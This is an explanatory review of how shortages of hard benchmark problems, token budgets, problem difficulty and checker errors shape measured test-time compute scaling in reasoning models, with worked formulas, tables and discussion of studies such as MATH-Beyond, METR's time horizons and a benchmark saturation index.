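# Benchmark scarcity and the measurement of test-time compute scaling in reasoning models

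## Test-time scaling and the argument that it needs more hard problems

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It may try an approach, check a result, abandon the approach and start another. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a problem, and researchers usually measure it in tokens, money or time. Models often score higher on mathematics, programming and science problems when they can use more test-time compute, an effect called test-time scaling.

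The amount of test-time compute that models use has grown fast. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an OpenAI researcher, reports that the company's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and its model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Scaffolds, which are programs that run a model in a loop with tools, now keep a model working for days or weeks.

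Researchers measure the gain from test-time compute on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One argument is that benchmarks are running out of hard problems. The best models already solve most of the problems, so scores level off as compute increases, whether or not the models are still improving. A rival explanation is that evaluators stop the models too early or test them under rules that hide the gain.

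### Three ways to spend more compute

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, picture everything a model could write in reply to a problem as a tree, where each branch is a choice of next token and each leaf is a finished answer. Test-time scaling methods differ in where on this tree they use compute.

Sequential scaling makes a single attempt longer. A controller can block the token that would end the model's answer, so the model has to continue, or it can add a critique and ask for a revision. This is simple to run because there is only one attempt to manage. But if the model misreads the problem early on, it can recover only by revising its own work later in the same attempt.

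Parallel scaling produces several finished attempts and then selects one. Voting, which submits the most common answer, takes the least compute. Brown's slides report that voting alone raised the score of Minerva, an early mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, though the gain levels off before 100 attempts. The alternative is a checker, such as a program that runs submitted code against tests or a second model that grades each attempt.

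Sampling more answers can lower accuracy if the final answer is chosen badly. Hariri and colleagues had an open-weight reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, answer 120 competition problems 80 times each. A single answer was right 75.6% of the time. At least one of the 80 answers was right for 91.7% of the problems, but taking a vote raised accuracy to only 78.3%. Picking the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average reduced accuracy to 65.8%, almost ten points below a single attempt.

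Search over partial solutions scores several unfinished attempts, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Accurate scores save compute by keeping the search away from attempts that are unlikely to succeed. But if poor scores cause the search to drop every beginning that leads to a correct answer, no amount of later compute can recover one. Many working systems combine these methods, for instance by searching first and then voting on what the search returns.

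One long attempt and many short ones can cost the same and still behave quite differently. Suppose a fresh attempt solves a problem with probability *q* within one block of compute. Then *K* fresh attempts solve it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K,$$

which for *q* = 0.1 and *K* = 10 comes to about 65%. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) explains why a single attempt ten blocks long need not follow this formula. The unfinished text may already contain a workable strategy and need only the room to carry it out, in which case the formula is too pessimistic. If the attempt has settled on a wrong idea, it is too optimistic.

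### The scaling curve

A scaling curve plots the average score on a set of problems against the budget, which is the most test-time compute that the evaluation allows on one problem. Hariri and colleagues define it as

$$G(B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P},\,\xi}\left[U_x\big(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi)\big)\right].$$

Here *x* is a problem from a population 𝒫, and ô is the answer the procedure returns within budget *B*. The randomness in the procedure is ξ, and *U* is the score of the answer, usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong. *G(B)* is therefore the expected score at budget *B*. A real benchmark has a finite list of problems, and the average score over that list estimates *G(B)*.

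The definition does not require the curve to rise, as the Qwen case shows. The curve depends on the voting rule, the checker and the method of measurement as well as the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, points out that one can record the score at many points along a single run or start separate runs with different budgets. The two methods agree only if the model works the same way whatever budget it expects, whereas people plan differently when they have a week instead of a day.

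Suppose one model attempts a set of ten problems. Its success rate on a problem is the probability that it solves that problem in one attempt under fixed conditions. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of the ten problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts at each.

| Problems | Success rate | Chance of a solution in 10 attempts | Chance of a solution in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
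| Four easy ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Problem 5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Problem 6 | 0.2 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Problem 7 | 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.994 |
| Three hard ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected coverage** | **47.5%** | **62.9%** | **69.9%** |

Coverage rises by more than 22 points, and the entire gain comes from problems 5, 6 and 7. If this is the best model available, the three hard problems are the test's headroom, meaning valid problems that the best models do not yet solve. If the answer key is wrong for one of them, the headroom is only two problems, and a perfect solver would score 90%.

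Now suppose that several later models all solve nine of the ten problems. The test has reached saturation, meaning that the best models score near its practical maximum and nobody can tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also ties saturation to the difficulty of differentiating models. The opposite state is the floor, which this model would hit on a test of only the three hard problems. It would score zero at both 1 attempt and 100, and the curve would be just as flat.

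A flat curve can have at least two explanations, and both can apply on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of five models tested on it, the oldest and the newest levelled off while most of the others kept improving. The test was probably too hard for the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to gain from more compute. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high average, but below the full 32 steps.

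The share of problems that a model solves only some of the time varies a lot from test to test. Hariri and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 80 times each. It never answered 650 of them correctly, always answered 341 correctly, and sometimes answered the other 2,609 correctly. SuperGPQA is multiple-choice, though, so lucky guesses account for some of the 2,609. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a smaller share for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, where the model always solves about a third, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest.

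A model that never solves a problem in 80 attempts may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 1%, it will fail all 80 attempts about 45% of the time.

### The scarcity argument

With these terms the argument that test-time scaling needs more hard problems can be set out in premises.

1. A scaling curve is an average over problems.
2. A problem that the model solves at every budget tested, or at none of them, adds a constant to that average and cannot move the curve.
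3. Better models and larger budgets turn more and more problems into ones that the model always solves, so a fixed set keeps fewer in between.
4. The failures and limits of reasoning models show only on problems near or beyond the edge of what the models can do.
5. Such problems are slow and costly to write and to check.
6. Therefore measured progress stops before real progress does.

The scaling curve is an average over problems, so problems with a constant success rate do not make it rise or fall. Which problems are constant depends on the token budgets tested. If a model's success rate on a problem is zero, repeated fresh attempts will not raise it, but one longer attempt can. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have classed it as a problem no model can finish.

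The claim that the middle empties out has its fullest statement in Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They model the power of test item *j* to tell leading models apart as

$$d_j=\phi(\theta_j-c_t)\,(1-z_j),$$

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models at time *t*, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 with the item's exposure to leaks and to developers tuning for the test. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item tells most when its difficulty matches the frontier. As *c* rises, the easy items fall away behind it and contribute less and less.

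By the same formula, an item far too hard for today's models becomes more useful for telling models apart as the frontier approaches it, a point often missing from the scarcity argument. As models improve, some problems become too easy to be useful, while others that were too hard come within range. The stock of useful problems shrinks only if the test holds few problems harder than the present frontier. That is probably true of many older benchmarks, but the people who built them could have included more hard problems.

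Esposito and Zhang assume that the price of an item rises faster and faster as its difficulty increases, and their result about replacement costs follows from this assumption. They support the assumption with data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour, where work that needs judgment and is hard to reduce to rules pays more. The data make the assumption plausible but do not establish how steeply the price rises. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reaches a similar view from practice, calling the classic recipe for a reasoning benchmark obsolete and its replacements more expensive.

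Two earlier papers reported that reasoning models fail once problems become complex enough. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles whose complexity the experimenters could raise step by step, instead of established mathematics tests, and found that the accuracy of models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell to near zero past a certain point. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that existing reasoning benchmarks contain only limited complexity, and showed that performance drops abruptly beyond it. Both papers tested models that are now well behind the frontier. The second paper's method also complicates the scarcity argument, because Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote a generator that produces hard problems without limit. If generated puzzles are good enough tests, hard problems are not scarce, and if they are not, it is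 less clear what the collapses on them show about reasoning in general.

Something close to the argument's conclusion happened to METR in 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The estimate requires both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Still, "stops" is a little strong, because the lower end of the interval remained informative even though the upper end was poorly constrained.

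METR then added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The supply of problems could therefore grow, though this took money and time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

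A scaling curve does not strictly need a large set of problems. According to METR's note on measures, OpenAI plotted the probability of solving one question, the Erdős unit-distance problem in geometry, against test-time compute. Such a curve shows real scaling on a very hard problem, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

### The rival explanation, and failures on easy problems

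McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, doubt that a shortage of hard problems is the main obstacle. Many evaluations allow a modest number of tokens and one submission, and a model that fails may have failed because of those limits. They gave models token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual defaults and let them submit repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, an existing set of expert questions from many disciplines, increasing the budget from the typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised the score by 11.9 points on average, or by 8.3 points in runs without feedback on whether the answers were right.

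Joel Becker's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a similar pattern on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The people who ran the early tests thought the models were so clumsy that their performance curves would soon flatten, but the curves kept rising. Brown makes a related argument for reporting performance against compute instead of as a single score.

Raising the token budget on the same problems should increase the score if the budget was too low, but should change it little if the curve flattened for lack of hard problems. McFadyen and colleagues found that the result depends on the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the score rose only 0.3 points when they raised the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million. But a flat result does not show that a lack of hard problems is the cause, because using the same tokens differently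 might still have helped.

Sometimes the two causes are hard to separate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of hacking tasks run with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, but kept it because without it the models succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time even under the cap. The low budget did hide capability, as the rival explanation holds, but the shortage of long tasks was a large part of the reason for keeping the budget low.

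Another objection disputes the premise that failures show only on hard problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks (2025)* used randomly generated, deliberately simplified problems and found that leading models still failed on them. Models have improved a great deal since that paper appeared in July 2025, but some failures on easy problems remain. Epoch AI's writer reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed a particular question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If easy problems can expose faults in reasoning, evaluators may need fewer hard ones to find those faults than the argument supposes. But an isolated error on a school problem does not help them measure how much a larger compute budget would improve a model's performance.

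### Slowing, hiding and distorting

People who worry about a shortage of hard problems often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the shortage slows progress, that it hides progress, and that it distorts comparisons.

The claim that scarcity slows progress is about training. Developers improve reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, so a shortage of hard checkable problems might leave the models with less to learn from, but only training experiments could show whether it does. The discussion below covers whether the other two claims hold, and it includes training only where it affects them. For example, a problem is no longer a fair test once a developer has trained on it.

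A shortage of hard problems hides progress if a model improves but its score does not. The natural check is to test old and new models on a fresh set of harder problems and see whether a gap in scores appears that was absent on the old set.

Comparisons between attempt budgets can mislead even while scores are still rising. In the ten-problem example, going from 1 attempt to 10 added about 15 points and going from 10 to 100 added only 7, which suggests diminishing returns. If the three impossible problems are replaced with three that the model solves 1% of the time, and the model and the other seven problems stay the same, expected coverage becomes 47.8%, 65.8% and 89.0% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The first tenfold increase now adds 18 points and the second adds 23, so someone deciding whether to pay for the larger budget would reach the opposite conclusion.

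## How problem difficulty shapes a scaling curve

In the ten-problem example, replacing three impossible problems with three very hard ones changed which budget looked worth paying for. To see why, start with one problem. If a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the earlier formula for fresh, independent attempts applies, and a model with success rate *p* solves the problem within *k* attempts with probability

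$$C_p(k)=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table below applies this to three problems, and then to a set of 100 problems, of which 80 are like the first, 10 like the second and 10 like the third.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| *p* = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| *p* = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| **Set of 80, 10 and 10** | **73%** | **87%** | **91%** |

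With the same model and method, the first tenfold rise in compute raises coverage by 10 points on the first problem, 55 on the second and about 1 on the third. On the mixed set, the first tenfold rise adds 14 points, the second adds 4 and the third adds 5, bringing coverage to 96% at 1,000 attempts. The third gain is larger than the second because the model now has enough attempts to start solving the ten hardest problems, so the earlier drop from 14 points to 4 did not mean that returns would keep diminishing.

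If the proportions are reversed, so that 80 of the 100 problems have a success rate of 0.001, the model scores 10%, 17%, 28% and 71% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Returns now seem to accelerate, even though the model has not changed.

### Each tenfold range of compute needs its own problems

Researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply it by equal factors. On that axis the slope of one problem's curve is

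$$\frac{dC_p}{d\ln k}=u\,e^{-u},\qquad u=-k\ln(1-p)\approx kp.$$

A problem adds most to the slope when *u* = 1, which means *k* is close to 1/*p*. For a success rate of 0.1, that is around 10 attempts, and for 0.001, around 1,000. Most of the rise in the chance of a solution happens near that point, from about 10% at 0.1/*p* attempts to 63% at 1/*p* and 95% at 3/*p*. A tenfold rise in attempts can add at most about 70 points to a problem's expected score.

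A test of test-time compute scaling needs a separate set of problems for every tenfold range of compute, with each set about ten times harder than the last. "Ten times harder" here means that the tested model's success rate is a tenth as high, which may not match how hard people find the problems.

On a test with equal numbers of problems at success rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, expected coverage is 3% at 1 attempt, 19% at 10, 43% at 100, 68% at 1,000, 91% at 10,000 and 100% at 100,000. In the middle of that range, each tenfold increase in attempts adds close to 25 points, so the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. It then flattens because the test contains no problems with a success rate of 0.00001. An evaluator who saw only the plot could easily mistake the flattening for a limit of the model.

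### Why the average looks smooth

Near-straight lines of this kind appeared in experiments before anyone had explained them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from open-weight models. (Its first author is not the Brown of the OpenAI slides.) On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

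For many models coverage grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with

$$c\approx\exp(a\,k^{b}),$$

where *c* is coverage and *a* and *b* are constants, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The fit was good on most tasks and visibly poor on one, a set of formal mathematics problems. The Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples, so their curve there lay flat on the floor.

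Each extra attempt shrinks a single problem's chance of remaining unsolved by the same factor. That chance therefore falls exponentially, but the average across problems falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to how the problems' success rates are distributed near zero.

Roughly, after *k* attempts the model has solved most problems with success rates well above 1/*k* and few of those well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with *p* below 1/*k*. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/*k*, so does the failure rate. More exactly, suppose the density of success rates near zero is *cp*^(*b*−1), with *c* and *b* now positive constants. Then for large *k*

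$$1-\text{coverage}(k)\approx\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,c\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp\approx c\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

The second step substitutes *z* = *pk* and uses the fact that (1 − *z*/*k*)^*k* approaches e^(−*z*). The gamma function Γ contributes only a constant factor because *b* is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires the distribution of success rates to have a power-law tail near zero.

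In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. At that exponent, ten times as many attempts still leave 46% of the remaining problems unsolved, and cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes almost 900 times as many attempts. They also ran two stronger models but gave no exponents for them, because those models solved almost everything within a few rounds. The stronger models may well follow a power law on harder problems, but HumanEval has too few of them to show it.

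The curve approaches a straight line on a logarithmic axis as *b* shrinks to zero and each tenfold range of success rates holds an equal share of the problems, as in the four-level test above. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed this distribution, with a lower limit on the success rate. Past that limit, the failure rate falls exponentially again. Any finite test has a hardest solvable problem, so a power law measured on it must eventually give way to an exponential decline or to a plateau where only problems the model never solves remain.

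How good is the evidence for this explanation? Schaeffer and colleagues plotted 128 MATH problems separately for the Pythia models and found an exponential decline on each. This is a weaker check than it looks. The usual estimator, which Brown and colleagues adopted, takes *N* samples of which *C* are correct and computes

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

When one problem's curve is calculated from only the number of correct samples, it comes out close to exponential almost automatically. The sampling procedure is a better reason to accept the exponential. Each sample starts from the same prompt with fresh randomness, so the samples are independent for a given model and problem.

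The average curve alone cannot show whether varying problem difficulty explains its shape. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted Brown and colleagues' curves with two models. In one, problems differ in difficulty. In the other, problems are equally difficult but attempts are correlated, so *k* attempts are worth fewer than *k* independent ones. Both models fit well at large *k*. Levi also showed that if varying difficulty explains the curve, an evaluator can recover the spread of success rates from it, though this kind of inversion tends to magnify noise.

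Extrapolating is also risky because early attempts mostly reveal the moderately hard problems, while the later part of the curve may depend on a small group of very hard ones that few early attempts solve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) used a small number of samples to predict coverage at many attempts, then compared the predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. Straight-line fits to the logarithms were inaccurate and often predicted coverage above 100%.

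Their method fits a distribution of success rates to the counts of successes and draws more samples for problems the model has rarely solved. It was more accurate across the models and datasets tested. It still has to assume the distribution's shape at success rates too small to observe, and with 10,000 samples per problem, they could not check success rates below about 0.0001.

### Better models use up the hard problems

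Brown and colleagues noticed that curves for models of the same family had similar shapes but sat at different places along the logarithmic axis. The formula suggests a reason. If a better model's success rate is *m* times as high on every hard problem, then

$$(1-mp)^k\approx(1-p)^{mk},$$

so each of its attempts is worth about *m* of the weaker model's. Its curve is the old curve shifted to the left, and it reaches the end of the test's hard problems *m* times sooner. To trace the same span of compute for a model ten times better in this sense, evaluators need problems on which the old model's success rate was ten times lower.

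On multi-step problems, *m* can be large even when the improvement on each step is not. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate a model's chance of solving a chain of steps as the product of its chances on each step. With a 30% chance per step, the chance of solving five steps is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Raising the chance per step to 70% gives 0.168, about 70 times as high. The problem then adds most to the curve at around 6 attempts instead of around 400.

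Wang and colleagues tested this on made-up algebraic systems, such as simplified cipher machines, that the models could not have seen before. They trained small open-weight models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the chain. Accuracy on the whole chain correlated with the product of the step accuracies, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96, although some untrained models scored too close to zero for the relation to appear. After training, the success rate reached at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the problems that the untrained models had failed in all 128 attempts.

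If a model must get every step of a problem right, its chance of solving the problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right. Test builders can therefore easily make problems that models rarely solve by adding steps, at least where a program can generate them. But those problems can stop being hard just as fast when a developer improves step accuracy. The product rule is only rough for current reasoning models because they can notice a bad step and go back.

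Training may change the shape of the tail as well as its position. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a scaling law for repeated attempts in a simplified linear model, where the scaling depends on how far training has gone. The derivation assumes independent trials and a perfect checker, so it suggests what could happen in language models but does not measure them.

### Ranking models and tracing a curve need different problems

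Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and admissions exams, offers another way to value a problem. In its simplest version, someone of ability θ answers an item of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}.$$

The item's information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of θ. It equals the squared slope of *p* with respect to θ, divided by the variance of the outcome. The slope and the variance both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information does too.

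The formula gives 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 0.9 or 0.1, and about 0.001 at a success rate of 0.001, the rate for the hardest problem in the first table. One attempt at a problem the model solves half the time is therefore worth about 250 attempts at that hardest problem. Like Esposito and Zhang's formula, this one peaks where a problem's difficulty matches the ability being measured.

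Problems that a model solves half the time are ideal for ranking models on a single attempt, but they are poor for tracing a scaling curve because the model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one within ten attempts, and further attempts add almost nothing. If the evaluator records only whether the model solved a problem within *k* attempts, the most informative single-attempt success rate for large *k* is about 1.6/*k*, or 1.6% at 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues derived a rule for dividing a fixed number of samples among problems when estimating coverage at *k* attempts. It gives the most samples to problems with success rates near 1/(2*k*), which is the same order of magnitude.

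A team that picks problems because they separate today's models well on one attempt will probably leave out the problems needed to measure scaling at large budgets. The resulting test can rank models well and still produce a flat scaling curve.

However, including very hard problems takes many attempts. Suppose the evaluator of the 80-10-10 set allows up to 100 attempts per problem and stops on each as soon as the model solves it. The ten hardest problems then use about 83% of all the attempts and produce, on average, one solution. Meir and colleagues found that the order of attempts matters for this reason. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repair tasks, giving every unsolved problem one attempt per round took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to reach the same coverage as working on each problem until it was solved. A curve plotted against total attempts can therefore look different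 from one plotted against attempts per problem, even for the same model and test.

### Where the formula fails

Everything so far assumes a perfect checker. Without one, a rare correct answer may be of no use. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried choosing a final answer by voting or with a model that scores answers, but over the same range the best of these methods improved accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

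If the right answer comes up 10% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, then with enough samples coverage approaches 100%, but voting almost always picks the wrong answer. Voting depends on the margin between the right answer and the most common wrong answer, so the 1/*p* rule no longer applies. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes a case in which power sampling, a method that favors text to which the model assigns higher probability, raised the total probability of correct answers but raised that of the leading wrong answer even more. Coverage could therefore improve while the margin shrank.

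A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect. If it accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, a problem the model cannot solve appears to have a success rate of 0.001, and has a 63% chance of being counted as solved after 1,000 attempts. At high numbers of attempts, the curve then reflects the checker's errors rather than the model's ability. Hariri and colleagues add that when a program or a second model picks the highest-scoring answer, accuracy can fall as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that happens to score well.

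Errors in the other direction, where correct solutions are marked wrong, are concentrated among the problems that appear hardest. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of a set of GSM8K school math problems, it failed every attempt on only one, and the official answer to that problem was wrong. Selecting problems for their very low success rates is therefore likely to pick up mistakes of this kind.

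Attempts may also not be independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that correlated samples and imperfect checkers often make real curves shallower than the formula predicts. Correlation matters little when every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt, but much more when the model sees its earlier failures or gets feedback from a test program. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis. These methods can do better than fresh attempts if the model learns from its failures, or worse if it repeats its mistakes.

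One long attempt departs furthest from the formula. Let *h*ⱼ be the chance that the *j*th block of compute produces the solution, given that the earlier blocks did not. The chance of a solution within *K* blocks is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{K}(1-h_j).$$

When each block is a fresh attempt, *h* stays constant at *p*, and the result is the coverage formula. In a long attempt, *h* changes as the work goes on, so the coverage formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

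On a curve for long attempts, such as those the UK AI Security Institute plots for hacking tasks, a problem adds most to the slope around the amount of compute at which successful attempts tend to finish. Evaluators still need problems spread along the whole axis, but many of them must take a long time to solve. A short problem with a tiny success rate can't replace these, because its successful attempts finish early.

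### MATH-Beyond: selecting problems that 1,024 attempts do not solve

A benchmark can have too few hard problems even for small models, if evaluators allow enough attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many open-weight base models, which researchers use as a starting point for further training, solve nearly all of two popular mathematics tests within 1,024 attempts: MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition.

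Some of that coverage may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%, which is evidence against guessing on that test. But only 15 of the 105 came from problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, where lucky guesses would matter most.

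Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, lets a base model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Either would raise the score on one attempt, but only solving new problems could raise the score at 1,024 attempts by much. Near-complete coverage on the popular tests left almost no new problems to solve, so those tests could hardly distinguish the two effects.

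They therefore built a test from problems that a small model had failed to solve. They started with 53,682 candidates and removed those with answers that were awkward to grade, then those that one 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. They took a random portion of the rest and kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini, both much stronger models, reproduced its listed answer. After they removed overlaps with standard tests, 184 problems remained. They ran 21 small models on these, 1,024 times per problem. On 181 of the problems, at least one model failed, and on 41, all 11 base models failed.

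Three models trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base solved between 5% and 10% of the problems the base had failed to solve. A fourth, trained from a larger base, solved 21%. Two Qwen3 models trained on a stronger model's long worked solutions solved 59% and 66%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what small models can already do, though they note that the Qwen3 models are not directly comparable with the others.

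The smaller gains could be due to luck. Under the coverage formula, a problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of being solved in the next 1,024 even without further training. Some of the problems selected as failures are therefore ones on which the base model was merely unlucky. If success rates had the tail that Levi fitted to earlier models, with an exponent of about 0.35, an unchanged model would solve about a fifth of its failed problems on a second run, though the tail in this heavily filtered pool may be quite different. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to re-run the base model first, but they expect it to score close to zero. Without that second run, gains of 5% to 10% are hard to tell from luck, but gains of 59% and 66% are probably too large for luck to explain.

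The selected problems are ordinary high-school competition mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate how hard they are for humans, and the median rating was 4 out of 10. The ratings are rough. One question appears twice among ten examples from the set of 41, rated 6.0 in one place and 4.5 in the other. Selecting from existing problems was enough to restore headroom for these models without writing harder ones, although the experiments took more than 20,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

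The same method is much harder to apply to frontier models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could confirm the listed answers because stronger models reliably solved the problems that the small ones could not. When the best models fail a problem, no stronger model is available to confirm the listed answer, so evaluators need a human expert, a formal proof or some other way to check it.

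## How benchmarks saturate

Small models needed up to 1,024 attempts per problem to solve nearly all of MATH-500. Frontier models no longer need that many attempts. By late 2025, the five best models on the MATH-500 leaderboard scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

Akhtar and colleagues studied how common saturation is and which kinds of benchmarks are most prone to it. From the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports by major AI developers, they kept text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added benchmarks to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English, bringing the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, and the analysis used 14 of those properties. By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

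Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models' scores are just as close together but not near the maximum score. On a stagnated test, a new kind of model or better tools can make scores rise again.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the model has to discover, shows how fast a benchmark can saturate. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By September a model had reached 99.9% under one of the two official setups.

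### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation from three numbers: the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of problems *n*. With scores written as fractions,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{a}}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

*SE* is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. *R* is the gap divided by *SE*. The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation and close to 0 when it is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, 0.9 or more as very high, and below 0.01 as very low.

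The exponent *a* matters a great deal. In ordinary statistics, it is 1 for independent problems. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to hundreds of thousands, and they did not want the few enormous ones to look unsaturated just because of their size. With an exponent of 0.5, a test of 1,000 problems is weighted as if it had about 32 problems.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 problems and the fifth-best scores 92%.

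| | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of problems | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gap in standard errors, *R* | 0.48 | 2.73 |
| Index, *S* | 0.79 | 0.0006 |
| Category | High | Very low |

The same two scores fall near opposite ends of the scale. A conventional 95% test requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, so the two models differ when *a* = 1. On any benchmark with more than about 116 problems, the default setting can label the benchmark highly saturated even though a conventional test would separate the first model from the fifth.

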